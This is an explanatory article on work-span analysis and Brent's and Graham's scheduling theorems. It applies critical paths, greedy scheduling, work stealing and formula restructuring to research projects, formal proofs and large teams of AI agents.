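# Work, span and Brent's theorem: how far proofs, research and engineering can be done in parallel

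## Tasks, dependencies and the longest chain

Work-span analysis is a way to calculate how quickly a group of workers can finish a job whose parts depend on one another. It was developed for parallel computers, where the workers are processors, but the same arithmetic applies to builders, scientists or AI systems. It shows how much sooner a job ends when more workers join, and how much waiting remains when their number grows without limit. Some waiting usually remains because some tasks need the results of others. For example, a team cannot analyse data before it has been collected, however many analysts it has.

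The question has become more practical now that very many workers can be available at once. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by proving that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The effort took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Whether 100,000 agents could have done it in nine hours depends on which steps needed the results of others, and these two figures don't show that.

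### Drawing the job as a graph

A dependency graph shows each task as a point, with an arrow from it to every task that must wait for its result. The graph has no loops, because tasks that waited for each other could never start. If neither of two tasks can be reached from the other by following arrows, they can run at the same time, though a schedule may still place one after the other.

To build such a graph, Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, asked what immediately precedes each job in an engineering project, what immediately follows it, and what can go on alongside it. They handled projects of up to 1,600 jobs this way. An arrow can represent constraints other than a flow of information. For example, when one job would endanger the people working on another, Kelley and Walker made the dangerous job wait for the other, although technically both could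 have gone ahead together. They also required each job to be complete before its successors begin. This does not limit what the graph can represent, because a job can be split. If a test run could start on the first half of the data, the planner draws the data as two tasks.

A small hypothetical research project has seven tasks. Reading, collecting data and writing code can all start on the first day. A baseline run needs the data and the code, and the theory needs the reading. The main experiment needs the baseline and the theory, and the write-up comes last.

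| Task | Days | Waits for | Earliest finish (day) | Latest finish (day) | Slack (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2 | nothing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Data | 4 | nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Code | 3 | nothing | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Baseline run | 5 | data, code | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Theory | 6 | reading | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Main experiment | 7 | baseline run, theory | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Write-up | 3 | main experiment | 19 | 19 | 0 |

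The work, W, is the total time of all the tasks, here 30 days, which is how long one person would need to do them all. The span, S, is the total time along the longest chain of dependent tasks. Three chains run from the start of this project to its end. The one through the data and the baseline run takes 4 + 5 + 7 + 3 = 19 days. The one that starts with the code and the one through the reading and the theory each take 18. The span is therefore 19 days. A chain whose length equals the span is called a critical path, and here it consists of the data, baseline run, main experiment and write-up. A graph can have several critical paths (NYU lecture notes).

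Depth is a cruder measure that counts the tasks in the longest chain, treating each as one step whether it takes an hour or a year. The project has depth 4, and each of its three chains has four steps. Depth can still be used when a record shows which step used which but not how long each one took.

A large graph has too many chains to list, so Kelley and Walker worked through the tasks in order. A task's earliest finish time is its own duration plus the latest of the earliest finish times of the tasks it depends on. The baseline run can end on day 9 at the earliest and the theory on day 8, so the main experiment starts after day 9 and ends on day 16. A second pass, backwards from the end, gives the latest time each task can finish without delaying the project. The difference between a task's latest and earliest finish times is its slack, which is how long the task can be delayed without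 delaying the project. Kelley and Walker called this total float, and they called a job critical when it had none.

Tasks on the same chain share their slack. In the table, the reading and the theory each have one day of slack, but it is the same day, so if the reading runs over by a day, the theory must start at once and take no longer than planned. This small slack also limits how much time can be saved by shortening the longest chain. If a ready-made data set cut the data task from four days to one, the project would end only one day sooner, because the other two chains would still take 18 days each.

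*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same definitions to teams of AI agents, with each call to an agent as a task. In this setting, the longest path by execution time determines when the answer arrives, while the cost is the total for all calls, whether or not they are on that path. Speeding up a call off that path therefore does not make the answer arrive sooner.

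### Three people and nineteen days

Three people can finish the research project in 19 days, the length of its longest chain:

| Person | Tasks (days of the project) | Days worked | Days idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | data (1–4), baseline run (5–9), main experiment (10–16), write-up (17–19) | 19 | 0 |
| B | reading (1–2), theory (3–8) | 8 | 11 |
| C | code (1–3) | 3 | 16 |

A fourth person, or anyone added after them, would have nothing to do, because no more than three tasks can be in progress at once. Three can start on the first day. The theory then follows the reading, and the baseline run follows the data. From day 10 there is only one task at a time.

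Extra people could start other projects. *Why "Deep" Often Means "Slow"* illustrates the difference between throughput and latency with university courses and their prerequisites. Any number of students can graduate each term (throughput), but a student whose chain of prerequisites lasts 100 terms still needs 100 terms to graduate (latency). Similarly, three hundred people could complete a hundred copies of the research project in 19 days, but they would still need 19 days to complete a single copy.

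### The two lower bounds

Write P for the number of workers and T_P for the time the job takes with that many. Two inequalities hold for every schedule:

T_P ≥ W/P

T_P ≥ S

Computer scientists call these bounds the work law and the span law. *Parallel Algorithms*, a chapter of the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, derives both. P workers do at most P days' worth of work in one day, so in T_P days they do at most P × T_P. The job contains W days' worth, so P × T_P ≥ W, and dividing by P gives the work law. The span law holds because a team of unlimited size could leave all but P of its members idle and copy the smaller team, so the smaller team can never be faster. More directly, the tasks on the critical path cannot overlap, so they take S days however many people are available.

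For one person, the work law limits the research project to no less than 30 days. For two or more people, the span law sets the minimum at 19 days. The work law alone would allow two people to finish in 15 days and a hundred people to finish in less than eight hours, but the span law still requires 19 days in both cases.

Both are lower bounds, and a real schedule may take longer. Two people need 20 days, because every task except the main experiment and the write-up must be finished before the experiment starts. Those earlier tasks add up to 20 days of work, which takes two people 10 days. The experiment and the write-up then take another 10 days. Brent's theorem limits how far a reasonable schedule can exceed the lower bounds.

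Dividing the work by the span gives the parallelism, W/S, which for this project is 30/19, or about 1.6. By the span law, no number of workers can speed up a fixed graph by more than this factor. It is also the average number of people working if the project runs in its minimum time. Once P exceeds the parallelism, the speedup must be less than P, so two people cannot halve the 30 days.

People are poor at judging parallelism by looking. In *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?* (2022), Charles Leiserson shows a graph of 18 equal tasks and asks readers to guess its parallelism, suggesting about 3 or 5 as possible guesses. The longest chain contains nine tasks, so the parallelism is 18/9 = 2, though Leiserson admits that it looks like more.

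Parallelism can lie anywhere between two extremes described in Princeton's *Scheduling Parallel Computations*. It is 1 if every task waits for the one before, so that work equals span, and N if N equal tasks can all run independently. A small job can have low parallelism even if a larger job of the same kind has much more. *Introduction to Algorithms* gives the example of a deliberately wasteful program for computing Fibonacci numbers, which splits each problem into two smaller ones. For the fourth number, the program has 17 tasks, eight of them on the critical path, and a parallelism of about 2.1. For later numbers, the work grows exponentially while the span grows only in proportion to the number's position in the sequence, so a moderately large case can keep even the largest parallel computer busy. Whether research is more like the seven-task project or the Fibonacci program is an empirical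 question, and the most important one for very large workforces.

Amdahl's law, which caps the speedup at 1/f when a fraction f of the work is strictly serial, is the special case of a job with one serial part and one perfectly divisible part. Few jobs have this structure, and for the rest the law's cap can be far too high. Course slides from MIT (2018) apply both methods to an 18-task graph with a span of 9. Three of the tasks are serial, a sixth of the total, so Amdahl's law gives a maximum speedup of 6, while work divided by span gives 2. In the research project, nothing can run beside the main experiment or the write-up, which make up a third of the work, so Amdahl's law gives a cap of 3. The true cap is 1.6, because the remaining 20 days of work contain a nine-day chain.

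If P workers finished a job in T_P hours, the same two bounds imply that its span was at most T_P and its work at most P × T_P. If everything the agents did counts as the job, the Navier–Stokes proof had a span of at most 88 hours and took at most 880,000 agent-hours of work, roughly a century for a single agent (this text's own arithmetic). The span could have been 80 hours, in which case ten times as many agents could have saved at most eight hours, or it could have been eight hours, in which case they might have saved nearly three days.

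### Two separate origins

In computing, the framework goes back to a 1982 paper by Yossi Shiloach and Uzi Vishkin on a parallel algorithm for maximum flow through a network. A full program for a parallel machine has to specify which processor does what at every moment. Shiloach and Vishkin first described an algorithm as a series of rounds, each with any number of simultaneous operations, and assigned the operations to processors later. This approach was called work-time, and later authors call it work-depth or work-span. Many textbooks write T₁ for the work, which is the time with one worker, and T∞ for the span, which is the time with infinitely many. SPAA, a research conference on parallel computing, cited the work-depth framework when it gave Vishkin its award in 2025.

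Project planners had arrived at the same graph a quarter of a century earlier. Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont took on the scheduling problem in December 1956, and a month later began working on it with James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand Univac. They called the longest chain the "main chain". Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM* that the name "critical path" came from the developers of PERT, a planning method that arose independently at about the same time. Kelley did not consider the network itself much of a discovery, since he thought it obvious to any mathematician of the 1950s, but using it to plan a construction site was new.

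### What the model assumes

The two bounds are theorems about graphs, so they apply to a real job only to the extent that a graph describes it accurately. That requires five assumptions, and violating each one has a different effect.

1. The team knows all the tasks at the start. Nobody discovers on day 12 that the project needs a second data set. Each task also occupies one worker, so where two people could share the coding, the graph should show two tasks.
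2. The team knows how long each task takes. Kelley and Walker used fixed durations where the variation was small. For applied research they considered random durations, and met difficulties that they called "partly philosophical and partly mathematical".
3. The dependencies stay fixed. The main experiment waits for the theory because someone drew that arrow. If the team finds another route to the same result, the 19 days are no longer a limit at all. The span law leans on this assumption more heavily than on any other.
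4. Communication is free. Every result reaches the people who need it at once, and nobody spends time dividing up the tasks. The textbook chapter likewise ignores the cost of scheduling, on the ground that it is generally small for computations with enough parallelism. Handovers and meetings can only add time, so both lower bounds survive them, though the 19-day schedule may not.
5. Workers are interchangeable. Anyone can do any task, and at the same speed. If only one member of the team could both collect the data and write the code, those tasks would take seven days in a row and the project 22. Faster workers push the other way. Serial speed, meaning how fast one worker completes one task, is separate from the number of workers, and the span in days depends on it directly: if everyone worked twice as fast, the project would end after nine and a half days.

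## How close a given number of workers can come to the limit

The work law and the span law give the earliest time at which a job could end. Reaching that time may take careful planning, but a team can come fairly close without a plan, as long as nobody is idle while a task is ready to start. Computer scientists call a schedule that follows this rule greedy. Every greedy schedule satisfies Brent's theorem:

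T_P ≤ S + (W − S)/P

The right-hand side equals W/P + S × (1 − 1/P), so it is always less than the sum of the two lower bounds.

The seven-task research project has 30 days of work and a span of 19, so by the theorem two people need at most 19 + 11/2 = 24.5 days. Their greedy schedules take 20, 21 or 22 days, depending on which ready task they pick first. For example, if they start the theory on day 3, straight after the reading, while the code is still waiting, the baseline run cannot start until day 8. The project then ends on day 22, two days later than with the best greedy schedule.

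### Counting full days and partly idle days

For the proof, suppose that every task takes one day. Call a day of a greedy schedule full if all P workers are busy, and partly idle if at least one has nothing to do. Let f be the number of full days and g the number of partly idle days.

On a partly idle day every ready task is in progress, because otherwise the idle worker would have taken it. The first task in any longest chain of unfinished tasks must be ready, because if it were waiting for another unfinished task, adding that task would make the chain longer. The team therefore completes the first task of every longest chain that day, and the span of the remaining work falls by one. The span was S at the start, so g is at most S.

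A full day completes P tasks and a partly idle day completes at least one, so P × f + g ≤ W, which means that f ≤ (W − g)/P. Adding the two kinds of day gives

T_P = f + g ≤ W/P + g × (1 − 1/P) ≤ W/P + S × (1 − 1/P)

and this is the bound. Longer tasks make no difference, even if workers never interrupt a task once they have started it. Whenever someone is idle, all the ready tasks are in progress, so the longest remaining chain gets shorter hour by hour, and the partly idle periods add up to at most S.

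No schedule can take less time than W/P or S. In the bound W/P + S × (1 − 1/P), the first term is therefore at most the best possible time, and the second is at most (1 − 1/P) times it. Their sum is at most 2 − 1/P times the best possible time, so a greedy schedule takes less than twice as long as the best one.

The bound also gives a minimum speedup. Write A for the parallelism W/S. Dividing W by the longest possible time, and then dividing top and bottom by S, gives

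W/T_P ≥ A/(1 + (A − 1)/P) = PA/(P + A − 1)

Eager, Zahorjan and Lazowska (1989), in *Speedup versus efficiency in parallel systems*, showed that the fraction of time the average worker in a greedy team is busy and the fraction of the maximum speedup the team reaches always add up to more than one. With P workers and a maximum speedup of A, the first fraction is at least A/(P + A − 1) and the second is at least P/(P + A − 1). If the workers are busy only 30% of the time, the team has therefore reached more than 70% of the speedup that any number of workers could give.

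### A job with a thousand days of work

Take a job with W = 1,000 days and S = 50 days, so that A = 20.

| Workers | At least (days) | At most, if greedy (days) | Speedup | Share of time busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 145 | 6.9 to 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 20 | 50 | 97.5 | 10.3 to 20 | 51% to 100% |
| 100 | 50 | 59.5 | 16.8 to 20 | 17% to 20% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50.1 | almost 20 | 0.2% |

Going from a hundred workers to ten thousand saves at most nine and a half days, and the speedup never exceeds 20.

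Both limits for ten workers are attainable. Suppose the job consists of a chain of 50 one-day tasks and 950 independent one-day tasks. If one person starts on the chain immediately, it takes 50 days, during which the other nine finish 450 of the independent tasks. All ten then need another 50 days for the remaining 500, so the job takes 100 days. If everyone begins with the independent tasks, those take 95 days, and one person then spends 50 more days on the chain while the other nine have nothing to do. This schedule is also greedy, but it takes 145 days.

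The range is widest when the number of workers is about equal to the parallelism, so good scheduling can save the most time there. With far fewer workers, almost any greedy schedule keeps everyone busy, and with far more, the chain determines the time whatever the other workers do. Kim (2011), in *Speedup Versus Efficiency in Parallel Systems*, a set of slides on the work of Eager and colleagues, explains that the parallelism is also a good approximation to the number of workers that gives the most benefit per unit of cost.

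### What Brent and Graham proved

The name "Brent's theorem" is only partly deserved, because Brent proved the scheduling bound as a lemma for another problem. In *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), he studied how fast several processors could evaluate a formula that had been rewritten to suit them. The lemma is that if unlimited processors can do a computation in t rounds, using q operations that each take one unit of time, then p processors can do it in time t + (q − t)/p.

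Brent's proof takes the rounds one at a time. If a round contains s operations, p processors can complete it in s/p steps, rounded up, which is at most (s + p − 1)/p. Summing over the t rounds gives the formula. The resulting schedule need not be greedy. For example, ten workers take two days to finish a round of 11 one-day tasks, and nine of them are idle on the second day even if tasks from the next round are ready. Brent therefore proved that some schedule meets this bound, but not that every greedy schedule does.

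Ronald Graham had in effect proved the stronger result eight years earlier, in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966). He studied machines that share a fixed list of tasks. Whenever a machine becomes free, it starts the first unstarted task on the list whose predecessors are all complete. Tasks can have any length, and machines don't interrupt them. Every greedy schedule can be produced this way by listing the tasks in the order they started.

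Graham worked backwards from the task that finishes last. If a machine was idle at some moment before that task began, the task was not yet ready, because it depended, directly or indirectly, on another task then in progress. Repeating this step produces a chain of dependent tasks, and whenever any machine is idle, another is working on a task in this chain. With P machines, at most P − 1 can be idle at once, so the total idle time is at most P − 1 times the length of the chain. The finishing time is the work plus the idle time, divided by P. Since no chain is longer than S, the finishing time is at most (W + (P − 1) × S)/P, which is the bound in Brent's theorem.

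Graham did not state this as a result, but went on to prove that changing the order of the list can multiply the finishing time by at most 2 − 1/P. He also gave examples that reach this ratio, so no smaller bound holds for greedy schedules in general.

The literature on parallel programming brought the two results together. Blumofe and Leiserson (1999), in *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing*, credit Brent and Graham with showing that schedules no longer than W/P + S exist, and credit Eager and colleagues, along with an earlier paper of their own, with a minimal extension to all greedy schedules. Given Graham's argument, the extension was indeed small. University courses credit the theorem in different ways. Kuszmaul (2007), in *Design and Analysis of Dynamic Multithreaded Algorithms*, calls it "Graham & Brent", and Stony Brook University also gives both names. Lecture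 notes from San José State University use the heading "Brent's Theorem (1974)", but add that in their setting the result is due to Blumofe and Leiserson. All of these courses teach the slightly looser form W/P + S. It is fairest to credit Brent with the formula and Graham with the guarantee for greedy schedules.

### An extra machine that delays the finish

Within these limits, a job scheduled greedily can take longer after someone adds a machine, shortens the tasks or removes a dependency. Graham credits P. Richards with pointing this out in 1960. Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies* gives a small example of the kind Graham studied, with nine tasks in the list order 1 to 9. Task 1 takes three hours, and tasks 2, 3 and 4 take two hours each. Tasks 5 to 8 take four hours each and must wait for task 4. Task 9 takes nine hours and must wait for task 1.

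| Machine | Schedule with three machines (hours) | Schedule with four machines (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | task 1 (0–3), task 9 (3–12) | task 1 (0–3), task 8 (3–7) |
| 2 | task 2 (0–2), task 4 (2–4), task 5 (4–8), task 7 (8–12) | task 2 (0–2), task 5 (2–6), task 9 (6–15) |
| 3 | task 3 (0–2), task 6 (4–8), task 8 (8–12) | task 3 (0–2), task 6 (2–6) |
| 4 | none | task 4 (0–2), task 7 (2–6) |

Three machines finish after 12 hours and four after 15. The fourth machine completes task 4 early, which makes tasks 5 to 8 ready before task 1 ends. When machine 1 becomes free at hour 3, it starts task 8, which is ahead of task 9 on the list. Task 9, which takes nine hours, then has to wait until hour 6. With three machines, tasks 5 to 8 are not ready at hour 3, so task 9 starts then.

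The other two anomalies occur in the same example. If tasks 5 and 6 no longer have to wait for task 4, three machines need 16 hours instead of 12. If instead every task becomes an hour shorter, they need 13 hours.

This is consistent with the span law. The longest chain, task 1 followed by task 9, takes 12 hours, so no number of machines can finish sooner. Four machines would also finish in 12 hours if task 9 were first on the list. Graham proved that going from n machines to n′ can multiply the finishing time by at most 1 + (n − 1)/n′. For a change from three machines to four, that limit is 1.5, and the actual factor here is 1.25.

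A natural remedy is to always start the ready task that heads the longest unfinished chain. With this rule, both three and four machines finish the example in 12 hours, and the thousand-day job gets the 100-day schedule instead of the 145-day one. But the worst case hardly improves. Graham reports that such a schedule can still take up to 2 − 2/(P + 1) times as long as the best one, which for ten workers is 1.82 instead of 1.9. Finding the best schedule generally requires a search, which Harvey Mudd College says takes much more computation than following a list.

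An extra worker may delay a particular schedule, but such anomalies matter less for large teams. A greedy schedule takes at most (W − S)/P longer than the span, and this margin shrinks with every worker added, so having a hundred times as many workers cannot delay the schedule by much.

### Scheduling without a coordinator

A greedy team only needs to know which tasks are ready now, not the whole graph in advance. But all its workers need to know this at once, and if ten thousand of them consult one central list, they will queue for it. Work stealing avoids this by giving each worker a separate list.

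When a task creates a subtask, the worker puts the parent task at the bottom of their own list and starts on the subtask. When they finish a task, they take the next one from the bottom of the list. A worker whose list is empty picks another worker at random and takes the task at the top of that worker's list, which is usually the oldest. If that list is also empty, they try someone else's. Blumofe, Joerg and colleagues' 1995 paper *Cilk*, which describes a programming system that uses this method, gives two reasons for taking old tasks: they tend to be large, so workers need to steal less often, and they tend to lie on the critical path.

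Blumofe and Leiserson proved that the expected time is at most W/P plus a constant times S, including the time spent on stealing. They did this by classifying each worker's every step as working, trying to steal, or waiting while another worker's attempt to steal is handled.

1. The working bucket ends up with exactly W dollars, one for each unit of work.
2. The stealing bucket receives, on average, at most a constant times P × S dollars. The next task on the critical chain is always at or near the top of somebody's list, and each attempt has a 1/P chance of picking that list. After a few times P attempts, someone has very probably carried out the task, and the chain has at most about S tasks.
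3. The waiting bucket receives, on average, no more than the stealing bucket.

The workers together put in P dollars per step, so dividing the total by P gives the time.

The original proof covers jobs in which each subtask returns results only to the task that created it. Blumofe and Leiserson mention a later extension to arbitrary graphs, where an unspecified constant multiplies both terms. *The Performance of Work Stealing* reports that work and span still describe the running time when the number of processors changes during the run.

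These results hold even if the team doesn't know all the tasks at the start. If a research team discovers on day 12 that it needs a second data set, W and S include the tasks this adds, and the guarantee holds for the resulting graph. The discovery may make the job much longer, but not knowing about it in advance adds at most a constant times the span to the finishing time.

In practice the constant is close to one. Blumofe and Leiserson found that W/P + S accurately predicts the running time of Cilk programs, and this can prevent serious mistakes. Kuszmaul describes a proposed change to Socrates, a chess program, that would have cut its running time on 32 processors from 65 seconds to 40. The change halved the work from 2,048 seconds to 1,024 but raised the span from one second to eight. On 512 processors, the original would take 2,048/512 + 1 = 5 seconds and the new version 1,024/512 +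 8 = 10. The two versions would take equal time on about 146 processors (this text's own arithmetic). A method that is faster with a small team can therefore be slower with a large one, and a trial with the small team will not reveal this unless someone measures the span.

### The cost of handing over results

So far we have assumed that each result reaches the next worker instantly. *Scheduling Precedence Graphs in Systems with Interprocessor Communication Times* (Hwang, Chow and colleagues, 1989) drops this assumption. In its model, each arrow in the graph carries a number of messages, and the time a message takes depends on which processors send and receive it.

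A greedy schedule made as if communication were free can become much longer once the delays are inserted. Hwang and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, the extra time approaches the total for all messages on all arrows, as if no two messages ever travelled at the same time.

They proposed a different rule, earliest task first. It takes account of where each input is and how long it will take to arrive, and starts whichever task can begin soonest on any free processor. The time is then at most

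(2 − 1/P) × (best time without delays) + C

where C is the communication along a single chain of tasks. The reason resembles Graham's argument. Whenever a processor is idle, either some task in a certain chain is in progress or a message between two tasks in that chain is on its way. Messages elsewhere in the graph travel while people are working on other things, so they add nothing. Even along the chain, only the messages that nobody's work covers count towards C.

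The same proof also gives a bound in terms of work and span: T_P ≤ W/P + S × (1 − 1/P) + C. Suppose that every task in the thousand-day job takes one day and every handover takes half a day. The longest chain has 50 tasks and 49 handovers, so C is at most 24.5 days. The upper limit on the time for a hundred workers rises from 59.5 days to 84, however many handovers the whole job involves. For ten thousand workers it rises from 50.1 days to 74.6. Adding workers does not reduce the delays along the chain, so a large team gains proportionally more from quicker handovers than a small one.

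The result assumes that messages never delay one another. That is reasonable for a network with spare capacity but not for a hundred people who all report to one manager. Reading a report takes up a worker's time, so it belongs in the graph as a task. The manager can read only one report at a time, so if the job can't end until the manager has read them all, the span grows with the number of reports.

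### Estimating the span from a timed run

Often nobody has drawn the graph, but someone has recorded how long the job took. If the work is also known, the bounds can be turned round:

(T_P − W/P)/(1 − 1/P) ≤ S ≤ T_P

The upper limit on S comes from the span law. The lower limit comes from solving Brent's theorem for S, so it holds only if the schedule was greedy. Multiplying the top and bottom of the lower limit by P gives (P × T_P − W)/(P − 1), which is the team's total idle time divided by P − 1. The divisor is P − 1 because a critical chain keeps one worker busy, leaving at most P − 1 others idle.

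Suppose that a hundred workers finish the thousand-day job in 58 days. They were available for 5,800 worker-days and worked for 1,000, so they were idle for 4,800. The span is then between 4,800/99 = 48.5 days and 58 days. If ten workers take 110 days, they are idle for only 100 worker-days, and the span could be anything from 11 days to 110. A timed run therefore gives a useful estimate of the span only if the team is large enough to run short of tasks.

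To calculate a lower limit on the span of the work that 10,000 agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, we would therefore need to know how long they were idle. If they were idle for half of that time on average, and only when no task was ready, the span was at least 44 hours (this text's own arithmetic). If they were always busy, the calculation gives a lower limit of zero.

Estimates of the span from real runs can be badly wrong, because the formula treats all lost time as waiting for a chain of dependent steps. Kuszmaul lists programs whose span Cilk measured directly, so the estimates can be checked. A fast Fourier transform with 4.3 seconds of work took 0.77 seconds on eight processors. The formula gives a span of at least 0.27 seconds, but the measured span is 0.002 seconds, over a hundred times less. For a matrix multiplication with far lower parallelism, the formula gives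 1.16 seconds and the measurement 0.57 (both estimates are this text's own arithmetic). The lost time in these runs must have come mostly from overheads, such as moving data and scheduling. The fewer workers there are relative to the parallelism, the larger the share of the estimate that comes from such overheads.

The formula also overstates the span when people wait for instructions while tasks are ready, because the schedule is then not greedy. Shared equipment can have the same effect. Two experiments may be independent in the graph but unable to overlap because the laboratory has only one microscope. Garey and Graham (1975), in *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints*, added limits of this kind to the scheduling model. Differences in workers' speed also make the estimate less reliable, because a chain takes longer when a slow worker is on it. Bender and Rabin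 (2002), in *Online Scheduling of Parallel Programs on Heterogeneous Systems with Applications to Cilk*, cover processors of different speeds.

The figure for the work, W, can be wrong too. Socrates explores chess moves that it may later abandon, so its total work changes with the number of processors, as Blumofe and colleagues note. If W is measured on one processor, the extra exploration on many processors is mistaken for idle time, and the estimated span is too long. Notes from Indiana University warn against timing the parallel program on a single processor, since it contains coordination steps that one processor does not need. That advice is good for judging whether working in parallel was worthwhile, but wrong for estimating the span, because W has to include every task that the processors actually carried out.

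Sometimes P workers finish more than P times as fast as one. Dive into Systems' *Parallel Performance Basics* gives an example in which adding processors also adds fast memory, so each operation takes less time. *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds* (2011) gives a badly chosen baseline as another possible cause. In either case, the formula gives a negative lower limit. If the tasks did run faster, the upper limit can also fail, because the longest chain at the old speed may have taken more than T_P.

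Except in that case, the upper limit is much more reliable than the lower one. Overheads, idle staff and shared equipment all lengthen T_P, so the span of the tasks the team carried out is still at most T_P. But even a perfect measurement applies only to the graph the team followed.

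## Shortening the longest chain by reorganizing the work

One way to add eight numbers is to add the second to the first, then the third to the result, and so on. This takes seven additions in a row, so the span is seven steps. Another way is to add the numbers in four pairs, then add the four sums in two pairs, and then add the last two sums. This also takes seven additions, but the longest chain contains only three of them.

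A recorded graph contains the dependencies of one way to do a job, and its span limits only how fast the job can be done that way. The span of the problem is the shortest span among all graphs that lead to the same result, so the recorded graph's span is an upper bound on it. For example, adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, which shows that seven steps are enough but not that they are necessary.

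Proving a lower limit on the number of steps requires an argument that covers every possible method, and there is one for addition. Each addition combines two numbers, so a result can depend on at most two inputs after one step, four after two steps and eight after three. The sum of eight numbers depends on all of them, so no method can compute it in fewer than three steps. For n inputs the limit is log₂ n, rounded up. Even this argument assumes a fixed set of operations, since a device that could add eight numbers at once would need only one step.

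### Rewriting a nested formula

Sums are easy to rearrange because the order of the additions does not matter. The expression a + b × (c + d × (e + f × (g + h))) looks less promising, since the innermost bracket has to come first and each of the seven operations needs the one before. But multiplying out the brackets gives a + bc + bde + bdf(g + h), and enough processors can evaluate that in four steps:

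| Step | Operations done at the same time |
|---|---|
| 1 | b × c, b × d, g + h |
| 2 | a + bc, bd × e, bd × f |
| 3 | (a + bc) + bde, bdf × (g + h) |
| 4 | the sum of the two results from step 3 |

The span falls from seven steps to four, while the work rises from seven operations to nine.

The main theorem of Brent's 1974 paper, for which he needed his scheduling lemma, is that something similar works for every expression. Brent showed how to rewrite any expression with n operands, built from additions, multiplications and divisions, so that p processors can evaluate it in at most

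4 log₂ n + 10(n − 1)/p

steps, however deeply the brackets are nested. For 1,024 operands and 1,023 processors this is 40 + 10 = 50 steps. Evaluating the original expression from the inside out can take as many as 1,023. An operand that appears three times counts as three.

The method cuts the expression near its middle. It picks out a subexpression X that contains more than half of the operands, but whose own two parts contain at most half each. It then treats X as a single unknown in the rest of the expression. However complicated the rest is, its value always has the form

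(A × X + B)/(C × X + D)

where A, B, C and D do not involve X, because adding something to a fraction of this form, or multiplying or dividing it, gives another fraction of the same form. In the example, X could be d × (e + f × (g + h)), so that A is b, B is a + bc, C is 0 and D is 1. Some processors can work out A, B, C and D while others work out X, and each group cuts its own smaller expression in the same way. The processors store every intermediate result as a numerator and a denominator, and divide only once, at the end. Each halving adds at most four steps for putting the pieces together, and 1,024 operands need ten halvings, which is where the 40 steps come from.

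Reorganizing the expression adds work, because nobody would need A, B, C and D if X were already known. The rewritten expression can take nearly ten times as many operations as the original. For the most deeply nested expression with 1,024 operands, Brent's formula gives 1,063 steps for ten processors, which is worse than the 1,023 steps that one processor needs for the original. The formula guarantees an improvement only with 11 or more processors (this report's own calculation). Expressions without division require less extra work, and the formula becomes 4 log₂ n + 2(n − 1)/p.

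Rewriting an expression can also affect accuracy, because computers round their results and two versions that are equal in exact arithmetic may round differently. Brent reported that the method for expressions without division is numerically stable, but the method for expressions with division is sometimes unstable.

He also showed that the theorem can't be improved much. Adding n numbers takes at least log₂ n steps and at least (n − 1)/p steps, so no method that handles all expressions can beat his by more than a factor of 14.

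Finding the rearrangement also takes time. Three years before Brent's paper, Philip Spira proved a matching result for logical formulas, showing that any formula of size n has an equivalent whose depth is proportional to log n and whose size is at most proportional to n². Buss, Cook and colleagues (1992) explain in *An Optimal Parallel Algorithm for Formula Evaluation* that using Spira's or Brent's method directly seems to need about (log n)² steps to restructure the formula, which is longer than it takes to evaluate the result. Methods developed after Brent's removed this delay. Gibbons and Rytter (1989), in *Optimal Parallel Algorithms for Dynamic Expression Evaluation and Context-Free Recognition*, gave one that takes time proportional to log n with n/log n processors, including the time spent on planning. The total work is then proportional to n, as it is for a single processor. A mechanical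 procedure can therefore find the short chain for a formula with little extra work, but no such procedure exists for research projects.

### Balancing a formal proof

Logicians can shorten the chains in proofs in a similar way. Frege systems are the usual textbook systems for propositional logic. A proof in one is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A proof of 1,024 lines may contain a chain almost that long.

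Let Bᵢ be the statement that lines 1 to i are all true. The implication "if Bᵢ, then Bᵢ₊₁" has a short proof that does not require Bᵢ to be established, so all the implications can be proved at the same time. Neighbouring implications then combine in pairs. For example, if B₁ implies B₂ and B₂ implies B₃, then B₁ implies B₃. For a proof of 1,024 lines, ten rounds of pairing are enough to prove that B₁ implies B₁₀₂₄, which includes the theorem. The depth of the new proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of lines. Its statements are far longer, since some contain the whole original proof, but its total size grows only polynomially.

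This rearrangement requires all 1,024 lines to be known already, so it reduces the depth of a proof that someone has found but gives no method for finding one quickly. Checking a known proof is even easier, because a different person could compare each line with the earlier lines it cites, all at the same time. The depth of a finished proof is therefore a poor guide to how long its discoverers had to wait. They could use a lemma once they knew what it stated, even if they didn't yet know how to prove it.

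### Fixing a statement or an interface first

If a later task needs only the statement of a lemma, planners can split the lemma into two tasks in the graph: stating it, which may take an afternoon, and proving it, which may take years. The later task can start once the lemma is stated. The proof assistant Lean supports this by letting people use a lemma whose proof is still missing.

The Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers, is an extreme example. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) describes it as a short statement with implications across number theory and beyond. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof in November 2026 that he had found with the AI model Claude. In the 167 years between, mathematicians proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is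 true, then ...". If they had waited for the proof, they could not have started on any of these until 2026.

Engineers do the same with interfaces. An interface is an agreed description of what one part will supply to another, such as a file format or the spacing of bolts. Suppose a product has ten components, each of which takes a month and builds on the one before. In series they take ten months. If the team first spends two weeks agreeing on the interfaces, then builds all ten components at once and needs two weeks to join them, it finishes in two months. In the seven-task research project, the team could start writing the code on the first day without the data only if it had already settled what the data would look like.

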